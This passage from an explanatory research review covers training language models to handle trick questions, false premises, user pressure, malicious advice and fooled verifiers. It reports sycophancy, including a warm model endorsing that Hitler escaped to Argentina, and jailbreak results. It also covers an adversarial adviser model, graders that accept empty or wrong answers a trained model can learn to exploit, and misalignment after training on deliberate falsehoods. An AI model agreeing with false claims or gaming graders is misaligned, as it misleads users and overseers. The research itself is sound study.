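Here ρ is the size of the surface change. The angle α measures how much of that change lies in directions that training covered, from 0° if all of it does to 90° if none of it does. *E* is the training error, which is zero when the model represents the training questions by meaning alone. κ measures the weakest surface variation that training covered, and μ is a lower limit on how much the meanings vary within each type of trap. *L* is the model's sensitivity to surface directions that training did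 not cover.

Better training reduces *E*, which affects only the first term. Suppose that ρ and *L* are both 1 and that √(*E*/μ)/κ is 0.1. With full overlap, *D* can be at most 0.1. At an angle of 30°, three quarters of the squared surface change still lies in covered directions, but the limit rises to 0.59. At 90° the limit is 1, and training on trick questions provides no guarantee. The actual change can always be smaller than the limit.

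Wang and colleagues did not measure any of these quantities in their models and treat the theory as a qualitative explanation. The theory also applies only to changes that preserve meaning. The gift-card version of the car-wash question is worded only slightly differently but has a different right answer, so a model that ignored such changes would get one of the two versions wrong.

### What changed after 72,000 trick questions

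The researchers trained three open models on trick questions, and the table shows each result before and after that training. For the first three safety tests, it gives the share of answers that a grading model rated unsafe or controversial, so lower is better.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trick questions, score out of 5 | 2.12 → 2.48 | 3.63 → 3.93 | 3.95 → 4.25 |
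| WildJailbreak (disguised harmful requests) | 83% → 72% | 82% → 64% | 77% → 47% |
| Strata-Sword (direct and disguised requests) | 59% → 50% | 38% → 40% | 34% → 30% |
| SafeDialBench (harmful requests in conversations) | 56% → 55% | 63% → 58% | 65% → 59% |
| Harmless requests refused | 4.8% → 4.4% | 4.0% → 2.0% | 4.0% → 2.0% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 84.1% → 79.3% | 91.5% → 84.8% | 74.4% → 72.0% |
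| MBPP (coding) | 67.4% → 63.4% | 82.6% → 82.4% | 84.6% → 86.2% |
| Average of five reasoning and coding tests | 72.9% → 71.3% | 80.3% → 78.8% | 78.4% → 78.5% |

Scores on new trick questions rose by about a third of a point for all three models. The 1,000 test questions came from the same forum as the training data, so the models improved on the kind of misleading case they were trained on. A grading model based 40% of the score on finding the trap and the rest on explaining it, referring to the details of the question and avoiding typical errors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote both the reference answers for training and the core of the grading guide, so a model could raise its score somewhat by learning to explain things as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does. An average score also doesn't show how many questions a model got right.

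The results on disguised harmful requests are the main evidence of transfer. The share of unsafe or controversial answers fell in eight of the nine comparisons, and by 9.2 percentage points on average across all nine. It fell most on WildJailbreak, where Qwen3-8B's share dropped by 30 points, though the model still gave such answers to nearly half of the requests.

Over-rejection of harmless requests did not increase. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, it fell from 4% to 2%, a difference of five prompts. XSTest can show whether a safety filter overreacts to alarming words, but not whether a model mistakes valid questions for trick questions. Testing that would require valid questions that resemble trick ones, such as one about walking to a car wash to buy a gift card. None of the study's tests included such questions.

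The losses in general ability were mostly in coding. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, the three models solved eight, eleven and four fewer problems after training. On MBPP, another coding test, one model lost 4 points and another gained 1.6. Results were also mixed on a test of school maths and a test of harder maths. The averages therefore changed little, even when coding scores fell.

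### With safety training added

Wang and colleagues next gave models ordinary safety training on 5,076 examples. Half were openly harmful requests, which the models learned to refuse, and half were harmless requests on sensitive subjects, which the models learned to answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Original model | Trick questions only | Safety training only | Trick questions, then safety training |
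|---|---|---|---|---|
| New trick questions, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.25 | 3.72 | 3.93 |
| WildJailbreak, unsafe or controversial | 77% | 47% | 65% | 41% |
| Harmless requests refused | 4% | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| HumanEval | 74.4% | 72.0% | 68.3% | 68.9% |

Training on trick questions first made the safety training more effective. Compared with safety training alone, unsafe or controversial answers were 12 percentage points less common across the three models and three safety tests. But all three models also refused harmless requests slightly more often, by 0.8 to 2 points. Training on trick questions had reduced over-rejection, but that reduction did not last through the safety training.

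The method helped less when combined with a stronger safety procedure that uses both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Starting from the models trained on trick questions lowered the average share of unsafe or controversial answers from 17.4% to 15.1%, and refusals of harmless requests from 4.2% to 3.1%. However, two of the nine safety results got worse, one of them by more than 6 points.

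### Trick questions or the training method

Wang and colleagues ran each training configuration once per model, so they have no estimate of how much scores vary from run to run. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little. The improvement on WildJailbreak is too large and consistent across the three models to dismiss as run-to-run variation, but its cause is uncertain.

No model received the same kind of training on ordinary questions, so the comparison measures the combined effect of trick questions and self-distillation, as the researchers state. They could have trained a control group on 72,000 ordinary questions, with a teacher whose notes gave the answers. If that group had also become safer, the trick questions would account for less of the improvement.

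DeepSeek-V4-Pro classified 681 of the questions in the data, or 0.95%, as being about safety, and other questions or notes may also contain safety advice. That is more than a quarter of the number of openly harmful requests used in the later safety training, which was only 2,538. The researchers did not retrain the models without the safety questions.

The DeepSeek model's results make it harder to attribute the safety gain to better detection of traps. The first stage of training raised its score on trick questions by 0.36, but after safety training, the version that had seen trick questions led the other by only 0.05. Its advantage on WildJailbreak barely changed, from 11 points before safety training to 10 after. If better handling of trick questions caused the safety gain, we would expect the two advantages to shrink together, although single runs aren't enough to settle this.

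The other detail comes from an analysis of the models' written reasoning on disguised requests. A grading model checked whether the reasoning correctly identified the requested action, and whether it started following a safety rule before any harmful planning began. After safety training, models that had first learned from trick questions were no better at identifying the action (the changes were −1.9 to +1.1 points, within the margin of error), but they followed a safety rule before any harmful planning 14 to 16 points more often. The trick questions apparently affected how the models responded to dangers they had identified more than their ability to see through the disguise. That fits poorly with the idea that the models learned to recover a request's hidden meaning, though written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what happens inside a model.

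### When the catch is gone

All 72,000 forum questions are supposed to contain a trap. A model trained on them has to identify the trap, since its response must explain the problem, but it never has to determine whether there is one. By contrast, half of the FalseQA questions are sound. If p is the share of questions whose obvious answer is wrong, H(p) measures how much remains to be learned about whether that answer is wrong by reading the rest of the question. In FalseQA, p is 0.5 and H(p) is 1 bit, while in the forum questions p is close to 1 and H(p) is close to 0.

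Pretraining may do the same with famous puzzles, because people write about them mainly for their surprising answers. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors. One hides a car and the others hide sheep. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a sheep and lets the contestant switch to the remaining closed door. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3, though most people think it makes no difference.

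Now suppose the host doesn't know where the car is, opens one of the other doors at random and happens to reveal a sheep. A contestant who first picked the car (probability 1/3) was certain to see a sheep. A contestant who first picked a sheep (probability 2/3) had a one-in-two chance of seeing the other one. Each of these combinations has a probability of 1/3, so switching makes no difference. The obvious answer, that the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the car, is now right. A model that recites the famous answer and recommends switching therefore rejects a sound case.

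Suppose 99 in 100 texts about doors, sheep and a host concluded that switching is better. Checking what the host knows could then improve a model's prediction of the conclusion by at most 0.08 bits per text on average. The 99% is illustrative, since the real share in any model's training text is unknown.

The car-wash question could become such a puzzle. A model trained on online explanations of why the answer is to drive could answer it correctly and still fail the gift-card version.

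### A Monty Hall problem with the opposite answer

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, reversed the famous answer in a different way. In their version, one of the two sheep belongs to a billionaire who will pay a lot to get it back. The contestant can recognize this "golden sheep" and wants to win it. The host knows which doors hide sheep but can't tell the two apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens one of the others that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do. It is the ordinary sheep. There were three possibilities at the start, each with a probability of 1/3:

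- The contestant picked the golden sheep. The host had to reveal the ordinary one.
- The contestant picked the ordinary sheep. The host could not have revealed it, so this possibility is ruled out.
- The contestant picked the car. The host revealed the ordinary sheep with a probability of 1/2.

The first possibility is therefore twice as likely as the last, so the contestant should keep the original door. The table compares the three versions.

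| Version | Wins by staying | Wins by switching |
|---|---|---|
| Host knows and avoids the car, contestant wants the car | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Host opens a door at random and reveals a sheep, contestant wants the car | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Host knows and avoids the car, contestant wants the golden sheep | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Avena and colleagues report that several of the models they tested said to switch, but they do not say how many, and this is a single problem. It is also not quite a sound case, because most people's first answer, that switching makes no difference, is wrong too. But the error suggests that the models were repeating the answer to the famous version, which is "switch", since a model that had made a mistake with the probabilities could easily have called the doors equivalent.

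### Counterintuitive probability problems

The golden sheep is one of 20 counterintuitive problems in the study, which Avena and colleagues published in June 2026. They adapted most of these from published puzzles and experiments and wrote some themselves. For comparison, they used 50 standard exercises from a university textbook. They tested a model from each of eight developers, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer, and gave each model every problem four times in each setting.

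The 16 versions averaged 0.96 on the standard exercises (1 means every answer was right), and nine exceeded 0.99. They averaged 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems, where the best score was 0.84, from ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning helped much more on the counterintuitive problems than on the standard ones, except with Mistral Large 3. Many of the counterintuitive problems need only elementary mathematics, so the researchers attribute most of the gap to misleading intuitions. However, they did not match the two sets for difficulty, and the standard exercises may be more familiar to models because they come from a widely used textbook.

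In a separate comparison, the researchers gave the models classic paradoxes in their usual form and then in disguised versions with the same mathematical structure but a different story. The models solved nearly all the classic versions, except for Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group reverses when the groups are combined. On the disguised versions, performance fell by more than 20% on average, and models without step-by-step reasoning did worst.

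Together with the golden sheep example, this suggests that models partly rely on recognizing a puzzle. Recognition gives them the right answer when the puzzle is unchanged. It doesn't help when the story is different, and it misleads them when the story is the same but the conditions have changed. A high score on the classic versions can't show whether a model applies the rules or remembers the answer.

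The size of the effect is uncertain. Some of the stronger models recognized the original puzzle despite the new story, which would make the measured drop too small. A new story can also make a problem harder to follow, which would make the drop too large. Avena and colleagues left one pair out of the comparison for that reason. They conclude that language models are "not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners". The scores support a narrower conclusion, since the best version solved most of the problems. Twenty problems are also too few to rank models that score close together.

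### False illusions

A picture can resemble a famous illusion without containing the catch. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. If someone redraws the picture with one line clearly longer, the obvious answer is right, but a model that has learned from many captions and articles that the lines are equal may still answer that they are. A test needs pairs of genuine and false illusions to reveal this shortcut.

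Neither Wang and colleagues nor Avena and colleagues trained a model on altered puzzles. The nearest evidence is Alam's board-game experiment, in which training on both the standard and the reversed rules helped more broadly than training on either alone. The equivalent for puzzles would be training on the usual version, a version without the catch and a version with a different catch. If the training data included only the first two, its only answers would be "switch" and "no difference", and the model could still fail on the golden sheep.

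### Consistency on elementary questions

Models released later in 2026 do well on simple questions when each question counts once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reported results for 18 models on 544 elementary questions with text or pictures. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, started from failures that people had shared on social media. That collection covered five broad areas: false-premise questions, logic, visual perception, arithmetic and following instructions.

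The final test has families of four closely related questions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family. Each of the five succeeded in every family on at least one of several attempts, so they had the ability but did not always use it. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less there than with text.

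The questions are harder than a random sample of elementary ones because the first question in each family was included only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, which is another form of adversarial collection.

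Families of variants can expose a memorized answer if some variants have a different right answer. Scores for the whole test are less informative about this kind of error because they combine 20 skills. A model that gets 98% right fails about 11 of the 544 questions, and all 11 could be of the same kind.

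## False claims from users and other sources

A user might ask a chatbot for the capital of France and add that they think it is London. In this misleading case, the surface cue is the user's opinion. Following users' opinions usually works, because people are probably right about most of what they tell an assistant. By the earlier calculation, a model therefore gains little in training from checking what users say.

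Sycophancy is the tendency to give the answer a user seems to favour even when that answer is wrong. The sound case is a user who is right, especially one who corrects the model's mistake. The claims in this section are stated openly, unlike false premises hidden in questions.

### How assistant data can teach agreement

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared Google's PaLM models before and after instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions. Each prompt included the user's view and a question with no right answer, on a subject such as politics or philosophy. After instruction tuning, the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, repeated the user's view 26% more often. Larger models also agreed with the user more than smaller ones did, possibly because they were better at working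 out which answer matched the user's view.

Agreement on such questions could just be politeness, so the researchers also wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Without a user's opinion, all the instruction-tuned models except the smallest rejected nearly every sum. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, models of every size tended to accept it, including those that had rejected such sums when no opinion was given.

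Wei and colleagues suspect that instruction data contain too little that distinguishes a user's opinions from their instructions. Consistent with this, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* that instruction-tuned models were significantly more likely than base models to accept false information from the user. Base models were more easily misled by text in the assistant's part of the conversation, and instruction tuning shifted this susceptibility to the user's part. Neither comparison shows which training examples are responsible.

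### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tried to change only a model's style. They had a language model write warmer versions of the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations, which contained 3,667 pairs of messages and replies. According to The Indian Express article *'Warmer' AI models are 60% more likely to generate errors*, the instructions asked for caring and validating language that kept the meaning and the facts. The researchers then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the new replies.

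The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The table shows how the gap between warm and original models changed when the researchers added a remark from the user to the question.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
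|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

(These figures come from several statistical analyses, and some of them put the gap for unaltered questions at 6.8 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for unaltered questions.)

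The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) gives the example of a user who thinks Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model answered that Hitler died in his Berlin bunker. The warm model called the question intriguing and said that declassified documents supported the idea.

A control experiment makes it unlikely that fine-tuning in general caused the errors. The researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies. Depending on the test, these models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models' general ability barely changed, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who ran only standard tests would therefore have missed most of the damage.

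In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim and colleagues did not add false claims to the training data, so the models' agreement with users' false claims must have come from the warm style. Perhaps learning to validate users' feelings also makes a model more likely to validate their claims, because the two kinds of reply use similar language. Training a model on many warm replies that correct the user would test this explanation.

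Some newer models still give in to users' false claims. WXXI News' *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem* describes a 2026 test in which five chatbots wrote true and false statements, checked them, and then faced a user who insisted on the false ones. Some chatbots went along with statements they had labelled false. Claude resisted best, while Gemini and DeepSeek gave in more often. In November 2026, BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* reported a study by UNESCO and University College London in which users could quickly talk popular models out of established scientific facts. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study that found that almost half of the known weaknesses of language models had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. Three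 had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

### Making the user's opinion uninformative

Wei and colleagues tried to remedy this by making the user's opinion useless as a cue. They built claims from 17 public collections of labelled text. For example, if a collection labels "this movie is great" as positive, a program can turn that into one true claim and one false one. The program then puts the claim into a fixed template. The user in the template has a random name, age and university, but is always a professor of linguistics. This user agrees or disagrees with the claim and asks whether the model agrees.

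| Claim | User's opinion | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "This movie is great" is positive sentiment | Agrees | Agree |
| "This movie is great" is positive sentiment | Disagrees | Agree |
| "This movie is great" is not positive sentiment | Agrees | Disagree |
| "This movie is great" is not positive sentiment | Disagrees | Disagree |

If the four combinations are equally common, the user's opinion doesn't help a model (p = 0.5 in the earlier calculation), so the model has to judge the claim.

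That works only if the model can judge whether the claim is true. If it can't, it can do no better than chance, and training on such examples may teach it to answer at random whenever a user gives an opinion. To prevent this, the researchers tested each model on the claims from 100,000 examples with the opinions removed, and dropped the examples it got wrong from its training set. They mixed the rest with ordinary instruction data at a ratio of five to one and fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps, which took between 20 minutes and six hours.

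When the researchers skipped the filter, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically on the false sums. When they used it to remove all the wrongly answered examples, the model rejected almost all of the sums, even when the user agreed with them. The other large models also became close to perfect, although the new training data contained no mathematics.

The smallest model got worse and accepted every false sum, with or without the filter. Wei and colleagues suggest it was mostly guessing when they asked it about the bare claims. A model that guesses between two options is right half the time, so about half of the claims it can't judge pass the filter.

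On questions without a right answer, the models repeated the user's view between 4.7% and 10.0% less often than before. This improvement is smaller than the one on the sums, but it shows transfer to a kind of question absent from the new data. The test with false sums is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because its wording closely follows the training template, including the professor who agrees with the claim. Every sum in the test is also false, so it can't show whether the models wrongly reject true ones, although the balanced training data make that unlikely.

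### False claims paired with corrections

In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025, revised 2026), Raza, Qureshi and colleagues trained models on real-world false claims, each clearly labeled as false and paired with a correction based on fact-checkers' work. They call the method immunization because it exposes a model to a small dose of these falsehoods. The researchers argue that false claims share linguistic features, such as vague sourcing and invented citations, that a model can learn to recognize.

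Researchers mixed 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science with 30,609 question-answer pairs from SQuAD, so that the false claims made up 5% of the examples. (The paper's appendix gives the number of false claims as 1,847.) They then fine-tuned four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on this mixture. The models' average rejection rate on 200 new false claims rose from 45.8% to 76.0%, and their average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%.

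The researchers also varied the dose for one of the models, Mistral-7B. All figures are percentages.

| Share of false claims | TruthfulQA | New false claims rejected | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.3 | 47.5 | 58.4 |
| 2% | 47.8 | 64.5 | 58.2 |
| 5% | 55.8 | 79.0 | 57.9 |
| 10% | 57.2 | 83.5 | 57.1 |
| 20% | 56.8 | 85.0 | 55.2 |

As in the earlier calculation, the first counterexamples had the largest effect. A 2% dose gave almost half the gain in rejections of a 20% dose. The largest dose added little and lowered general knowledge by 3.2 points. (Raza and colleagues report a loss of 1.9 points, which is the drop from the 10% dose.) They recommend a dose of 5% to 10%.

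Training on one subject transferred partially to others. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of new false claims about health, 68.5% of those about science and 61.8% of those about politics. The paper does not give the rates for each subject before training, so the size of the gain on politics is unknown.

None of the reported tests shows how often the models reject true claims. This is a serious gap because the training data do little to teach a model to accept them. All the claims in the mixture are false, and the truthful examples are questions about Wikipedia passages, so a model could keep its loss low by rejecting anything phrased as a claim. The trained models still failed to reject about a quarter of the false claims, so they do not reject everything, but they may reject many true claims too. Raza and colleagues acknowledge this danger, giving the example of a model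 that refuses to discuss vaccines at all. Pairing each false claim with a similar true one, as the FalseQA annotators did with their questions, would penalize a model for rejecting every claim.

The method also trains models to reply to claims, not to read documents that contain them. A model that corrects a user's false claim might still repeat the same claim after finding it on a web page.

### Training a model to assert what it holds to be false

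Raza and colleagues insist on the labels because they fear that unlabelled falsehoods would poison the model. One experiment suggests that the harm could go beyond a few wrong facts. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (November 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to harmless questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels from slightly wrong to absurd. They then asked the model unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, meaning those that showed harmful behaviour or attitudes.

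In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. The other three subjects showed the same trend, and general ability barely declined. The trained model gave wrong answers when it wrote its own, but on multiple-choice questions it still assigned more probability to the right ones. The researchers think this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

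They then tested training on single facts, which is closer to what developers do when they update a model. They chose 12 recent events for which the model strongly preferred the true outcome, and wrote two sets of training data for a false version of each. One set came from a model told to assert the false version and never admit it was false. The other described a coherent world in which the false version was true. Training on the second set produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Within each type of data, misalignment was higher when an internal measure showed that the model still favoured the true fact after training.

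These are correlations, and the two sets also differ in wording, so something other than what the model treats as true could be the cause. Filters would not have caught the problem. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact set, but the same classifier and a second filter flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

The result supports labelling false claims in training data, because a model that learns to correct a claim does not have to assert it. It also gives a reason to remove conversations in which an assistant endorses a user's mistake, since these may also train a model to state claims it would otherwise reject. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test such conversations.

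### Resisting bad persuasion and accepting good persuasion

A model that never changes its mind is safe from false claims, but nobody can correct it. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, built training data for both sides from arguments between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

1. Both models answer a trivia question separately, so that they often disagree.
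2. They take turns to reply. At each turn, a model writes several alternative replies under different instructions, for instance to argue from logic or emotion, or to be accepting or resistant. The conversation branches like a tree.
3. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.
4. A program scores each reply. It gives one point if the reply contains the right answer and adds the scores of all the replies that follow from it.
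5. Preference training then favours the higher-scoring of two alternative replies to the same message.

The score of a reply *y* is therefore

*s*(*y*) = correct(*y*) + Σ *s*(*y*′),

where correct(*y*) is 1 or 0 and the sum covers the direct replies *y*′. A reply that only says "I disagree" earns no point itself, but it scores 2 if it leads to two right answers.

Most of the resulting pairs rewarded resistance, so the researchers discarded some to make the two sides equal in number. They also trained models on each side alone. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent. The first column comes from a test in which an opponent argues for a false claim over several rounds. For the next two, a user doubts the model's answer and asks whether it is sure. The last two come from new arguments, where the model has a right answer to defend in half the cases and a wrong one to give up in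 the other half.

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Right before "Are you sure?" | Right afterwards | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 73.1 | 40.1 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Accepting only | 85.8 | 65.2 | 55.7 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Resisting only | 15.1 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Both | 22.7 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

The model trained on resistance accepted only 13.7% of right corrections (last column), although this training method looks best on the misinformation test alone. In one example, the question was who besides Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. The other speaker correctly named Martin Peters, but the model still answered that the goal was an own goal by a German player.

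The "Are you sure?" test could also mislead by making the resistant model look stable. Its accuracy dropped by only 0.4 points after the challenge, but it had already fallen from 73.1% to 43.9% before the challenge. In some training runs, the model had learned to refuse to answer at all, which probably also explains why it kept fewer right answers than the original model. Its average over the last two columns is 32%, whereas a model that never changed its answer would score 50%.

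The trade-off was clearer in the smaller models. Training Mistral-7B on resistance alone raised the share of right answers it kept from 25% to 65%, but lowered the share of valid corrections it accepted from 66% to 22%. Training it on both resistance and acceptance gave 53% and 59%, a much better average than training on resistance alone.

The benefits of balanced training also extended beyond trivia. The misinformation test uses other question collections, and similar benefits appeared when a trained model worked in a team on questions that need everyday reasoning. Before training, the larger model's accuracy in a team depended on which model went first, because it could adopt the weaker model's mistakes. On these reasoning questions, the team was 5.3 points less accurate when the 70-billion-parameter model went first than when the 8-billion-parameter model did. With balanced training, the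 order changed accuracy by only 0.8 points.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined when a trained Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer. The probabilities the model gave to its first answer and to the alternative predicted its choice about 96% of the time. Neither how confident the other speaker sounded nor whether the alternative was right made a significant difference, so the training taught the model to compare the two answers using what it had already learned. This training has the same limit as the method of Wei and colleagues, because a model with a firm misconception will probably keep it even when the user is right.

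### Advice from other models

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the most capable models are best at resisting bad advice, as one might expect given that judging a claim takes knowledge. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can make the puzzle unsolvable by pushing a box into the wrong place. One language model played while another gave advice, either to help the player or to make it fail. The adviser received the solution from a planning program, so its own skill at the puzzle did not matter.

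The researchers use "vigilance" to mean the ability to tell good advice from bad. To measure it, they count the cases in which a player follows good advice or ignores bad advice, subtract the cases in which it does the opposite, and divide by the total, which gives a score from −1 to 1. They leave out cases where the advice could not have changed the result in the adviser's favour, such as good advice on a puzzle that the player solves anyway.

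| Player | Puzzles solved alone | Vigilance | Vigilance after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | −0.07 | −0.06 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast both solved nearly every puzzle without advice, but GPT-5 was the most vigilant of the five models and Grok 4 Fast the least. When given bad advice, GPT-5 still solved about 88% of the counted puzzles and Grok 4 Fast about 24% (vigilance scores of 0.76 and −0.52). Skill therefore did not guarantee vigilance, though the study can't rule out some connection between them with only five models and ten puzzles. A warning that the adviser might be malicious helped Gemini 2.5 Pro a lot and DeepSeek R1 hardly at all.

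A later version of the paper tests newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, on web browsing, merging code and online shopping. Robinson and colleagues also asked the models to estimate how good the recommended actions were. The estimates averaged −0.47 for harmful actions and +0.54 for helpful ones, so the models could tell the two apart when asked, but they often followed the harmful advice anyway.

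To use these estimates, the researchers built a procedure around the models that compares an action's estimated value with a threshold. They set the threshold according to how well a model does the task without help. The table shows the average success rate over the three tasks, which was 71% without any advice.

| Protection | With bad advice | With good advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
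| A warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Threshold on the model's own estimates | 67% | 74% |

Both forms of protection made the models reject some good advice. The threshold protected against bad advice much better than the warning did, and it did about as much harm when the advice was good. Its level also mattered, since success with bad advice fell to 1% when the researchers set it at 0.2 for every model.

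Neither protection changes a model's training. The two Llama models that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained on balanced data got better at resisting bad persuasion without getting worse at accepting good persuasion, so similar training might avoid the drawback seen here. But these models argued about trivia, where a model can compare two short answers. In a task with many steps, it would have to judge what would happen if it followed the advice.

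## Models that grade answers: learning from convincing wrong solutions

Developers mainly use verifiers either to choose the highest-scoring of many solutions written by a model or to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. Both methods favour high-scoring solutions, whether or not they are right. The wrong solutions that matter most are therefore the ones the verifier scores highest, and a random sample of wrong solutions contains few of them.

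A kennel has three German shepherds, which each eat 5 kg of food a day, and two bulldogs, which each eat 3 kg, so it needs (3 × 5 + 2 × 3) × 7 = 147 kg a week. This problem comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), where two language models wrongly answered 56 and 49. The other wrong answers in the table and all the scores are invented. Each score is the probability that a verifier gives to the solution being right.

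| Rank | Answer | Fault in the solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Counts one dog of each breed | 0.93 |
| 2 | 147 | None | 0.90 |
| 3 | 147 | None | 0.84 |
| 4 | 21 | Gives the food for one day | 0.61 |
| 5 | 147 | None | 0.55 |
| 6 | 49 | Counts one shepherd, and takes 2 kg as the bulldogs' daily food | 0.30 |
| 7 | 105 | Leaves out the bulldogs | 0.22 |
| 8 | 42 | Leaves out the shepherds | 0.12 |
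| 9 | 280 | Multiplies all the dogs by both amounts of food | 0.08 |
| 10 | 8 | Adds 5 and 3 and stops | 0.03 |

If a score above 0.5 counts as acceptance, the verifier is right about eight of the ten solutions. But a developer who keeps the highest-scoring solution gets the answer 56, while a simple majority vote would have given 147.

By the measure used earlier, the verifier's loss is 3.8 bits on the top solution, 1.4 bits on the answer 21, and 1.2 bits on the other five wrong solutions combined. If a developer can label only one wrong solution, the verifier will learn the most from the top one. A random choice would pick it one time in seven, and five times in seven it would pick a solution that the verifier already rejects.

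Sampling more candidate solutions makes the problem worse. Suppose one solution in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any right one. The chance of drawing at least one is 1% with 10 candidates, 33% with 400 and 96% with 3,200. In reinforcement learning, the model can also learn to write such solutions more often. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker grading models may accept very long wrong answers and so mislead the model being trained. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that grading models have accepted answers that had no content, and that adding such answers to their training data as negative examples substantially reduced the problem.

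### Labels from the final answer

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifiers on solutions that a model had sampled, without looking for convincing ones. They used GSM8K, their collection of about 8,500 school maths problems, and worked in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a model to write solutions. They stopped after two passes through the training problems, because longer training made its solutions too similar to one another.
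2. The model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. They trained a verifier on these labels. It had to predict after every token whether the solution was right.

To solve a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. With 6 billion parameters, this combination did slightly better than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters that wrote a single solution. The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems. Cobbe and colleagues think that with so few problems, it learned their right answers before it learned what correct reasoning looks like.

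Even with plenty of data, the verifier may have relied partly on shortcuts. A small verifier worked well with a large solution writer, which suggested to the researchers that verifiers often use rough cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly. The 6-billion-parameter model's results improved with up to 400 candidate solutions and then declined. The researchers attribute the decline to larger searches eventually finding solutions that fool the verifier. Taking a vote among the highest-ranked solutions helped. It worked best with the top three to five solutions when there were 100 candidates, and with about the top 30 when there were 3,200. In the kennel example, a vote among the top three gives 147.

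Labels based on the final answer are also sometimes wrong, since a solution can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. The verifier rejected some correct solutions too. In one published example, it may have done so because the problem mentioned both "4 times" and "4 potatoes".

### Labelling each step of a convincing solution

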